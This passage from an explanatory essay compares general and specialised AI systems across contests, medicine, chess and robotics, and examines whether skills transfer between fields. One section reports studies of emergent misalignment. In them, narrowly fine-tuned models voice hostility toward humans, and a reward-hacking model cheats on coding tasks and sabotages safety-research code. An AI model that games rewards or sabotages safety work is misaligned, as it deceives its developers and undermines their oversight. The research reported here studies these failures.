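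The two systems did not compete on equal terms. OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning and ran it on the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi took part live. OpenAI reports that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search found no leaked problems. o1-ioi scored 362.14 when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, so it could write gold-medal programs but could not reliably select them. The comparison shows that one generation of general progress outweighed specialisation, but it did not include an o3 tuned for the contest, which might have scored higher still.

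Later results suggest that hand-designed procedures still help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-level result on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Its method samples many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups, much as OpenAI did for o1-ioi. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 562 out of 600 on the 2026 problems with an ordinary coding agent, and 600 with the paper's workflow, in which a separate session of the model reviews each answer and sends it back for repair.

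### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to attempt the 2024 problems (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a pre-trained language model with the learning method from AlphaZero. A version of Gemini first translated about a million written problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on the resulting library, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts at 80 million problems. Each proof that passed the check became training data for the next attempt. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it found a full solution.

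The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one below the gold threshold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini solved five problems and scored 35 points. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that it worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Official IMO coordinators graded its answers. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems. The general approach therefore solved one more problem than the specialised one had, in less time and without human translators. But the 2025 problems were new, so the two approaches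 were not tested on the same problems.

The word "general" also needs qualifying here, because Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, calls the Gemini entry a "custom research model". The publicly available models tested for *MathArena* (2025) did much worse, scoring below 40 per cent on the same olympiad. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then reached gold level with publicly available models by making them repeatedly check and correct their own proofs.

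The best evidence that the Gemini entry was more than an olympiad specialist came from a university programming contest two months later. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that an advanced version of the same model reached gold level by solving 10 of the 12 problems. AlphaProof could not have entered that contest because it only proves statements in Lean.

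By 2026 several systems had full marks, but the scores rest on different kinds of grading:

| System at IMO 2026 | Score out of 42 | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | IMO graders, as the companies describe it |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 (gold threshold 29) | IMO graders |
| Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | 42 each | AI agents, in a private test by an investor |

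The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports the first and third results, and notes that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the investor's test, and that much of the press treated all six perfect scores as equivalent.

Grading by models isn't equivalent to official grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's own checking models and a separate jury of models from other companies both scored NVIDIA's entry at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of models credited proofs that earned only one point each from the official graders.

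The investor's test included a system from Axiom Math, a company that builds specialised provers, alongside general models. All four systems got full marks, so the test can't show which kind is better.

### One model and its own specialists

NVIDIA's work also allows a cleaner comparison, because both of its specialists started as the same general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One learned by imitating about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems.

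Moshkov and colleagues gave all three models the same 30 problems. Each model wrote 128 proofs per problem, judged them itself and revised the best for up to eight rounds. The outside jury of models then scored the results out of 210 points.

| Model | Accepted proofs, round 1 | Accepted proofs, round 8 | Best proof for every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Specialised by imitation | 70 | 147 | 165 |
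| Specialised by reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |

The first two columns count only problems for which the model had accepted one of its own proofs. The imitation-trained specialist started with twice the general model's score, but its lead had shrunk to two points by the eighth round. Continued searching had made up for most of the benefit of the extra training. The other specialist still led by 18 points at the end.

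Even this comparison held only the number of attempts equal. In a related run, the imitation-trained specialist used about 1.6 billion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or less) to make 128 first-round attempts at every problem in the set. The general model used about 0.3 billion, a figure derived by subtraction from the published totals. Some of the specialists' advantage may therefore have come from writing longer proofs.

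The models differed more in how they judged proofs. On a set of especially difficult proofs, the general model accepted 32 per cent of those the jury thought wrong, while the imitation-trained specialist accepted under 5 per cent. But the specialist also rejected 69 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 23 per cent for the general model. NVIDIA used all three models to write proofs and only the two specialists to judge them during the search.

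### Finance and medicine

BloombergGPT was an early attempt to build a language model for one industry. Bloomberg trained it in 2023 on about 700 billion tokens, roughly half of them from financial documents, and it beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* compared it with GPT-4 later that year and found GPT-4 well ahead on most of the tasks both had been tested on. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76 per cent correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations, a labelling task that requires little reasoning.

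GPT-4 was a much larger project, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of training on financial text. It does show how quickly a specialised model can lose its advantage when its owner can't match the spending on general models.

The top score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, alternated between specialised and general models. Med-PaLM 2, which Google tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 per cent in 2023. Microsoft researchers then raised the score of GPT-4, a general model, from about 82 to 90.2 per cent without retraining it. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, asked it to reason step by step, and took its most common answer after shuffling the options several times. Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, reached 91.1 per cent in 2024. Later that year OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, scored about 96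 per cent with a simple prompt.

A medically tuned model does not always outperform even its own base model. Jeong and colleagues tested publicly available medical language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), choosing prompts to suit each one. With three examples in the prompt, the medical versions beat their base models in about 12 per cent of comparisons, tied in about half and did worse in the rest. The base models' training data probably already covered most of the relevant medicine. The tests used examination questions, and a high score on these does not show that a model can examine a patient or run a clinic.

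### Chess, proteins and weather

General language models are much further behind in chess. The best engines, such as Stockfish, have ratings above 3,500 on lists based on games between computers. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general language models, and some lost games by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Computer and human ratings use different scales, and language models have improved since, but the gap was more than 2,000 points, so the best engines are probably still far ahead.

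A transformer, the basic network design that language models use, can play strong chess. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers trained one on ten million games with Stockfish's evaluation of each position. It had 270 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Its advantage over a chatbot was training on billions of examples of good chess judgement.

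AlphaFold, the main example Goldfeder and colleagues use, won by a wide margin in 2020, but its competitors were also specialised. Ordinary language models are a poor comparison because they are trained mostly on prose and would have to produce accurate positions for thousands of atoms. Meta's ESMFold, which built on a broad model of protein sequences, was a closer rival. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. AlphaFold therefore does outperform broader models of biology, but by less than a comparison with a chatbot would suggest.

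Weather forecasting also relies on data unlike text. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, beat the leading European forecasting system on about 97 per cent of the measures GenCast's developers chose. The European system calculates the physics of the atmosphere, so this comparison was between two specialised systems. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) is more relevant to the choice between narrow-first and general-first paths. Its developers first trained it on a wide range of weather and climate data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. It outperformed existing forecasting systems in each of these areas. Aurora is narrow compared with GPT-3, but it followed a general-first path within its field.

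### General models that use specialised tools

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a general model can gain by calling specialised programs. They used 50 university-level problems from PutnamBench, a collection of contest problems written in Lean, and required complete proofs that passed Lean's check.

| How GPT-5.6 Sol worked | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Answered directly, without tools | 3 |
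| Could run code and check intermediate steps | 46 |
| Also had the reviewing workflow and a library of proven results | 50 |

The researchers call these figures provisional. The checker has no method for finding a proof, but it shows the model exactly where an attempt has failed, and the model can then fix the error.

Specialised provers have a larger advantage on harder problems. In the official results for Lean-Eval, a set of 304 research-level problems, GPT-5.6 solved 112. Several systems built for formal proof did better, led by AxiomProver with 246. With Zhang and colleagues' full workflow, GPT-5.6 solved 251, a small lead over AxiomProver, but the workflow used far more computation than a single attempt. On a sample of 100 of the problems, the ordinary coding agent stopped improving at 34 after about 30 hours, while the workflow kept improving and reached 63 over 150 hours.

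Part of the workflow resembles a specialist that the general model builds for itself. After each accepted proof, an agent stores the useful intermediate results so that later attempts can reuse them. GPT-5.6 completed one long algebra proof by combining three of these results. Some of the specialised provers also depend on general models. Aleph Prover, for example, used GPT-5.2 when it solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench.

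This third outcome supports each path in a different way. In chess and protein structure, superhuman specialised systems arrived first and remain useful as tools. The breadth comes from the general model, which has to understand the request, choose the tool and interpret the answer, while the specialists remain narrow even when connected. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialists and having engineers design how they work together. In practice, a general model now does much of that coordination, as Ngo expected when he argued that Drexler's services would need a broad coordinator.

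### Small models trained for one job

Specialised models can also cost less to use. In 2025 OpenPipe, a company that sells training tools, used reinforcement learning to train a general model with 14 billion parameters to answer questions using an email inbox. OpenPipe reported that the trained model was more accurate than OpenAI's o3 and cost about one sixty-fourth as much per question. The training and test questions came from the same kind of generator, which favoured the trained model, and OpenPipe had a commercial interest in the result.

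*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a model with only 350 million parameters completed about 78 per cent of a set of tasks that involve calling other software, against 26 per cent for ChatGPT. But the ChatGPT figure came from an early model, and the small model had trained on examples made for the same benchmark. The result shows that a tiny model can learn a fixed routine well, but not that it would beat a frontier model of 2025.

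The saving matters most for frequently repeated tasks. In a hypothetical case where tuning a small model costs $500 and saves five cents per task, the saving covers the tuning cost after 10,000 tasks. A company that answers a million customer messages a month would reach that point within hours, but a mathematician with one hard problem would not recover the tuning cost.

General models have become cheap too. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that the general model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 olympiad for about 12 cents, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for about $3.23. NVIDIA's system, with its two specialists, used about 4,800 processor-hours to score 30. Cline, which makes a coding agent, published the best scores from its own unofficial runs, so its 30 points may be weaker evidence than NVIDIA's. Even so, a large price difference can favour the general model.

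### What predicts the winner

The type of data best explains where general language models match specialised ones. General models have caught up in fields that people write about at length, such as medicine and finance, and in mathematics and programming, where the answer is text. They remain behind where text describes the relevant data poorly. This could change if developers added enough of that data to general training, as Aurora's developers did within one field.

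Easily checked answers help both specialised and general models. Because Lean identified the correct proofs, AlphaProof could practise on millions of problems and GPT-5.6 could repair its own attempts. Fields with checkable answers are therefore well suited to specialised models, but a specialised model may not lead for long if the answers are also text. In chess, where checking is just as easy, specialised engines have stayed ahead of general models.

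General models have a bigger advantage when a task needs context that nobody can specify in advance. BloombergGPT kept its lead in labelling names, a task that hardly changes from one document to the next, but lost to general models on questions about a company's accounts. Price decides many of the remaining cases, because a small model is cheaper to run and only needs to be good enough at a job that somebody repeats millions of times.

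### Unequal conditions

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 olympiad problems, first in their makers' own coding agents and then in AutoFyn, a system that manages long tasks. One general model, GLM 5.2, rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points with no change to the model. That 11.3-point gain is larger than the 7-point difference between the combined score of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024 (28) and Gemini's score in 2025 (35). GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, so the measured gap between the two models depends heavily on the software.

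Developers have often trained general models, too, for the kinds of tasks used in these comparisons. The models' reinforcement learning usually includes programming and mathematics, and Google gave its 2025 olympiad entry a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. So o3's win over the specialised o1-ioi doesn't come from general training alone, and o3 may even have had more training in programming. These contests show that one model can have many specialised skills at once, but they can't show how much each skill benefits from the others.

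The online essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* offers a bet that 1,000 separate narrow networks would beat one general system at any real business or military objective if both sides had equal data, computing power and memory. None of the contests above comes close to meeting those conditions. The general models that keep winning usually have far more computing power, so the essay's prediction could still be right.

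However, comparing models at equal budgets may be the wrong way to forecast which systems will come first. A general model's larger budget is one of its practical advantages, since no specialised financial or medical model has as many buyers to share the cost.

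## Whether abilities rise together or separately

A general model's larger budget produces more improvement if training in one field also improves the model in others. A developer who built the first superhuman chemist would then have made much of the progress needed to build a superhuman lawyer, and the narrow-first and general-first paths would soon lead to similar systems. If training improves a model only in the field it was trained in, developers have to fund each field separately, and superhuman specialised systems could stay specialised for years.

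### An attached skill or an integrated one

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, described two extremes. His example is a model that is superhuman at writing fast CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips.

At one extreme, the skill of writing kernels works like a weak, narrow AI attached to the model. The model can give it work and use the results, but this part can't draw deeply on anything else the model knows. Developers could separate it and give it to people as a small model. The main difference would be that people would use it a little less fluently than the large model does.

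At the other extreme, the skill is integrated. The model writes fast kernels by combining general problem-solving with strategies it picked up from practice, some of which are useful elsewhere. With very little further training, it could apply those strategies in a quite different field. Nobody could move this skill into a small, weak model, because that model would either write much worse kernels or have to be generally capable itself.

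We can therefore test whether abilities are integrated by trying to separate one from the rest. Google DeepMind's small chess network plays at grandmaster level but can do nothing else, so strong chess is possible without general ability.

Greenblatt thought most skills of 2025 frontier models were close to the attached extreme, especially heavily trained ones such as competitive programming. He expected skills to become more integrated as models improved, and to be mostly integrated by the time AI could do virtually all human cognitive work. Even then, he thought, AI might combine its skills less well than people do and make up for it with speed, memory and enormous knowledge.

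Others questioned his evidence for this shift. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's o3 seemed to have improved at tasks it had not been trained on, but outsiders don't know what its training included. For example, o3 was good at working out where a photograph was taken. Photographs with location data are easy to collect, so OpenAI may have trained it to do this.

### Training in one field and testing in another

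Researchers can avoid that problem by controlling the training themselves. An early example is Gato, a DeepMind system that Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained one network with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, mostly by having it imitate records of specialised programs at work. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks.

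Gato showed that many skills can share a network, but not that they help one another. To test this, the researchers held four tasks out of pre-training and compared how well versions of Gato with different pre-training learned them from a limited number of examples. Pre-training on other control tasks generally helped, except on the Atari game Boxing, possibly because it looks so different from the other training data.

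Training a language model on code can improve its other abilities, though far less than it improves programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models pre-trained on text alone with models also trained on code. Adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and scores for world knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, while programming scores rose about twelvefold.

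For current models, the more important question is how far the benefits of reinforcement learning spread, since developers concentrate it on tasks with checkable answers. Mathematics and programming do seem to help each other. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave two models reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only:

| Model | Gain on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) | Gain on a programming test (LiveCodeBench) |
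|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14.6 points | 6.8 points |
| 14 billion parameters | 17.2 points | 5.8 points |

The gain in programming was between a third and a half of the gain in mathematics. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found transfer from a less likely source, logic puzzles. They trained a model on about 5,000 puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and its score on an older set of AIME mathematics problems more than doubled.

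Gains in mathematics carry over less to areas further from it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics gained little in the other areas, and some got worse.

The training method seemed to explain part of this. Huan and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved it in other fields too, whereas imitating another model's worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own answers, so the model doesn't have to change as much as when it learns to reproduce another model's answers.

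Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found another limit in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 92,000 problems from six fields and compared the effects of training on different fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly required training on the same kind of problem. The researchers point out that pre-training covers mathematics, programming and science much better than the other three.

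This pattern would make sense if reinforcement learning mainly made a model better at using what it had learned in pre-training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times. The models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded more often on the first attempt. But with enough attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems, so the training had apparently not added new solutions.

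*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with correct rewards raised one mathematics model's score by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they seem to have strengthened useful habits the model already had. Training with random rewards failed on models from other families. Someone who saw only the higher score might have concluded that the training problems had taught the model a general skill.

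There is also evidence that longer training can add new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wide range of problems, and it solved some that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Nearly all these experiments used small models and modest amounts of training. Frontier developers use much larger models and far more training, and they cover many more fields, so transfer in their models may be stronger.

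### Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

Behaviour can spread much further than skill. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. When they asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave such answers about 6 per cent of the time.

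The code alone did not cause this. In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were the same, but the model did not become hostile elsewhere. The model seems to have generalized from the implied intention to harm the user.

Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

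Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that a pattern linked to morally dubious characters in the pre-training text became more active after the harmful training. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

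The effect can also come from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

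These experiments show that narrow training can change something a model uses in all its work, which matters for the danger from general systems. They are weak evidence that abilities spread in the same way, because the models did not become more capable. Pre-training had already taught them to write as many kinds of character, and a small amount of further training changed which one they used. That further training could not have taught them chemistry they did not already know.

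### One number behind many scores

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing many models across many tests. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at law, a general factor may account for both. The simplest version is:

score of a model on a test = loading × general ability + task-specific part

Each model has one general ability, and each test has a loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that ability. The task-specific part covers everything else, such as extra practice for that test. The figures here are invented, with scores measured in standard deviations from the average model:

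| | Mathematics (loading 0.9) | Law (loading 0.8) | Grasping objects (loading 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, general ability 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After broad improvement, general ability 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| After training on mathematics alone | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the last row, general ability stays at 1 and the task-specific part for mathematics rises by 0.9. Both improved models have the same mathematics score, so that test alone can't show which kind of progress occurred. If the task-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for mathematics and law but only 0.18 for mathematics and grasping.

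Real language models fit this picture fairly well on standard tests. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of about 100 publicly available models and found that a single dimension accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the variation, and three together for about 97 per cent. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three distinct factors in 29 models, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests researchers include.

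Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of general capability. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, all estimated from the scores together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. If the benchmark's steepness is 0.1, a model 14 points more capable should score about 80 per cent, and if the steepness is 0.3, it should score about 98 per cent. This lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks, including old ones that no longer separate the best models. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

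According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The newest score in a Globaia chart of Epoch's data is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the best score would have reached about 167 or 168, so 174 is several points above the trend. The jump may be temporary, and Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or tests.

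Epoch AI notes that progress sped up around the time developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning. That training focused on checkable tasks, so a faster rise in a broad index could mean that the training also improved other abilities. However, the index contains many tests of mathematics, science and programming, the fields developers were training for.

The ECI can't show whether general ability is a single thing, because its formula assumes that it is. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch therefore looked for a second dimension. It found one on which some models were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, while others had the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of this dimension, hence the title. The differences suggest that developers' choices affect what a model is good at, even among models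 with the same general capability.

### Why a common factor need not be a common mechanism

In an imaginary industry, every company sells a chess network and a translation network as one product. The networks are separate, and training one does not improve the other. One company spends $1 million on each network, another $10 million and a third $100 million. The companies that spend more have better networks of both kinds, so a statistician who tested the products would find a strong general factor.

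Some of the general factor in language models could arise in the same way. When developers scale up a model, they usually increase its size, computing power and data for every subject at once. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. We would expect this result whether general ability came from a shared mechanism that improves with scale or many separate skills improved with scale independently.

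The same doubt applies to people. Someone who is excellent at chess may learn programming quickly because chess taught them something useful, or because they were already bright. Correlations across many individuals can't show which explanation is right, as with the general factor in primates. Transfer experiments can, because researchers give one version of a model extra training and leave everything else unchanged.

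The choice of systems also affects the result. Most of these studies include only language models, which all learn from similar text. If they included specialists such as Stockfish and AlphaFold, the general factor would look weaker. The factor describes how language models have improved so far, which doesn't mean that a developer who wants one extraordinary skill has to improve everything.

### Games with no instructions

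A test of unfamiliar tasks can show more about generality than another test of school subjects. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced simple turn-based games that have no instructions and require no language or specialist knowledge. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so unnecessary actions lose points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

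AI systems improved extremely quickly over six months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

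The two scores for Astra come from the same model run with different harnesses, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model has to decide which notes to keep as it plays. The other, the provider's adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

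OpenAI had complained about the standard test setup in July. It found that the setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its text output to about a sixth. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, replied that it avoids company-specific settings in official scoring to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

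The 37-point gap between Astra's scores therefore measures how much memory support it needed, not progress over time. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent. Astra could evidently work out the games but was much worse at choosing what to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do both. The adapter score is more relevant to a company that wants to use the model, because products normally include such support.

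A harness can also contain solutions written by people. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness designed by hand for the test, and zero on an unfamiliar game. Astra's adapter contained no strategies for particular games.

Astra's methods are some evidence that abilities rise together. It invented a compact, algebra-like notation to record objects, rules and plans. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it wrote programs to search mazes and predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize calculates that, with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Skills from mathematics and programming seem to have helped it with games that contain neither, although nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that it was trained on similar games.

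That possibility is serious for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. The Decoder reports that it improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, answered that one bad result could be isolated, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few of his own games. Ning later agreed that the gains extended beyond ARC-AGI-3, though they were far smaller elsewhere.

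More models have since scored at or near 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These are probably adapter scores, because the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent. So the best general models can now learn small, unfamiliar worlds with fixed rules. Real work is messier, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

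### Where profiles are still uneven

Success on one kind of test can still be a poor guide to success on a closely related one. ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the same series, uses static puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. On ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5 per cent on those puzzles and 2.55 per cent on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5 and 5.81 per cent. GPT-6.2 is only a few points ahead of them on the puzzles. Even allowing for the harness, the difference is very large, and a single index of capability would hide it.

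AI systems have also had difficulty learning over longer periods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggled to improve with experience. That result predates GPT-6, so it may no longer hold for the best models.

The unevenness also appears in ordinary use of the newest models. In November, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, described GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at understanding what its user wants. The post collects users' impressions and isn't a controlled test, but it fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that very capable systems will keep making errors few people would make. They add that such errors don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, just as a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system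 is good at anything else.

The clearest recent measurements come from tests with a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine frontier models write code to control the robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task before being tested with changed rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. Astra played a toy piano perfectly, and all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without touching the packages.

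None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. The models that moved a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

The controls may explain some of this weakness. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to all ten, with no change to the model. But the models had plenty of general ability and five practice runs at the laundry task, which most people could do on their first attempt.

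## Automated AI research as a specialised route to superintelligence

A model that can't load a washing machine might still be excellent at AI research, which requires no physical skill. If it were good enough, it could help build a better model, which could help build a better one still, until some later model could do physical tasks and everything else. This would be an unusual narrow-first path because the first superhuman system's only specialty would be making other AI systems.

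### From one skill to all the others

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, so the explosion he described starts from a system that is already general.

Drexler thinks a cycle of AI improving AI could start without a generally capable system. AI research consists of tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. He reasons that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can eventually take over all the tasks in AI research, and that the cycle will speed up as it does.

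Epoch AI has since made a first attempt at a full list of these tasks. It is modelled on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks and skills. A long list fits Drexler's picture of research as many separate jobs, but doesn't show that separate systems could do them well, which Ngo doubted.

The best-known version of this route is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It has four milestones:

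| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work in AI research as well as the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | August 2027 |
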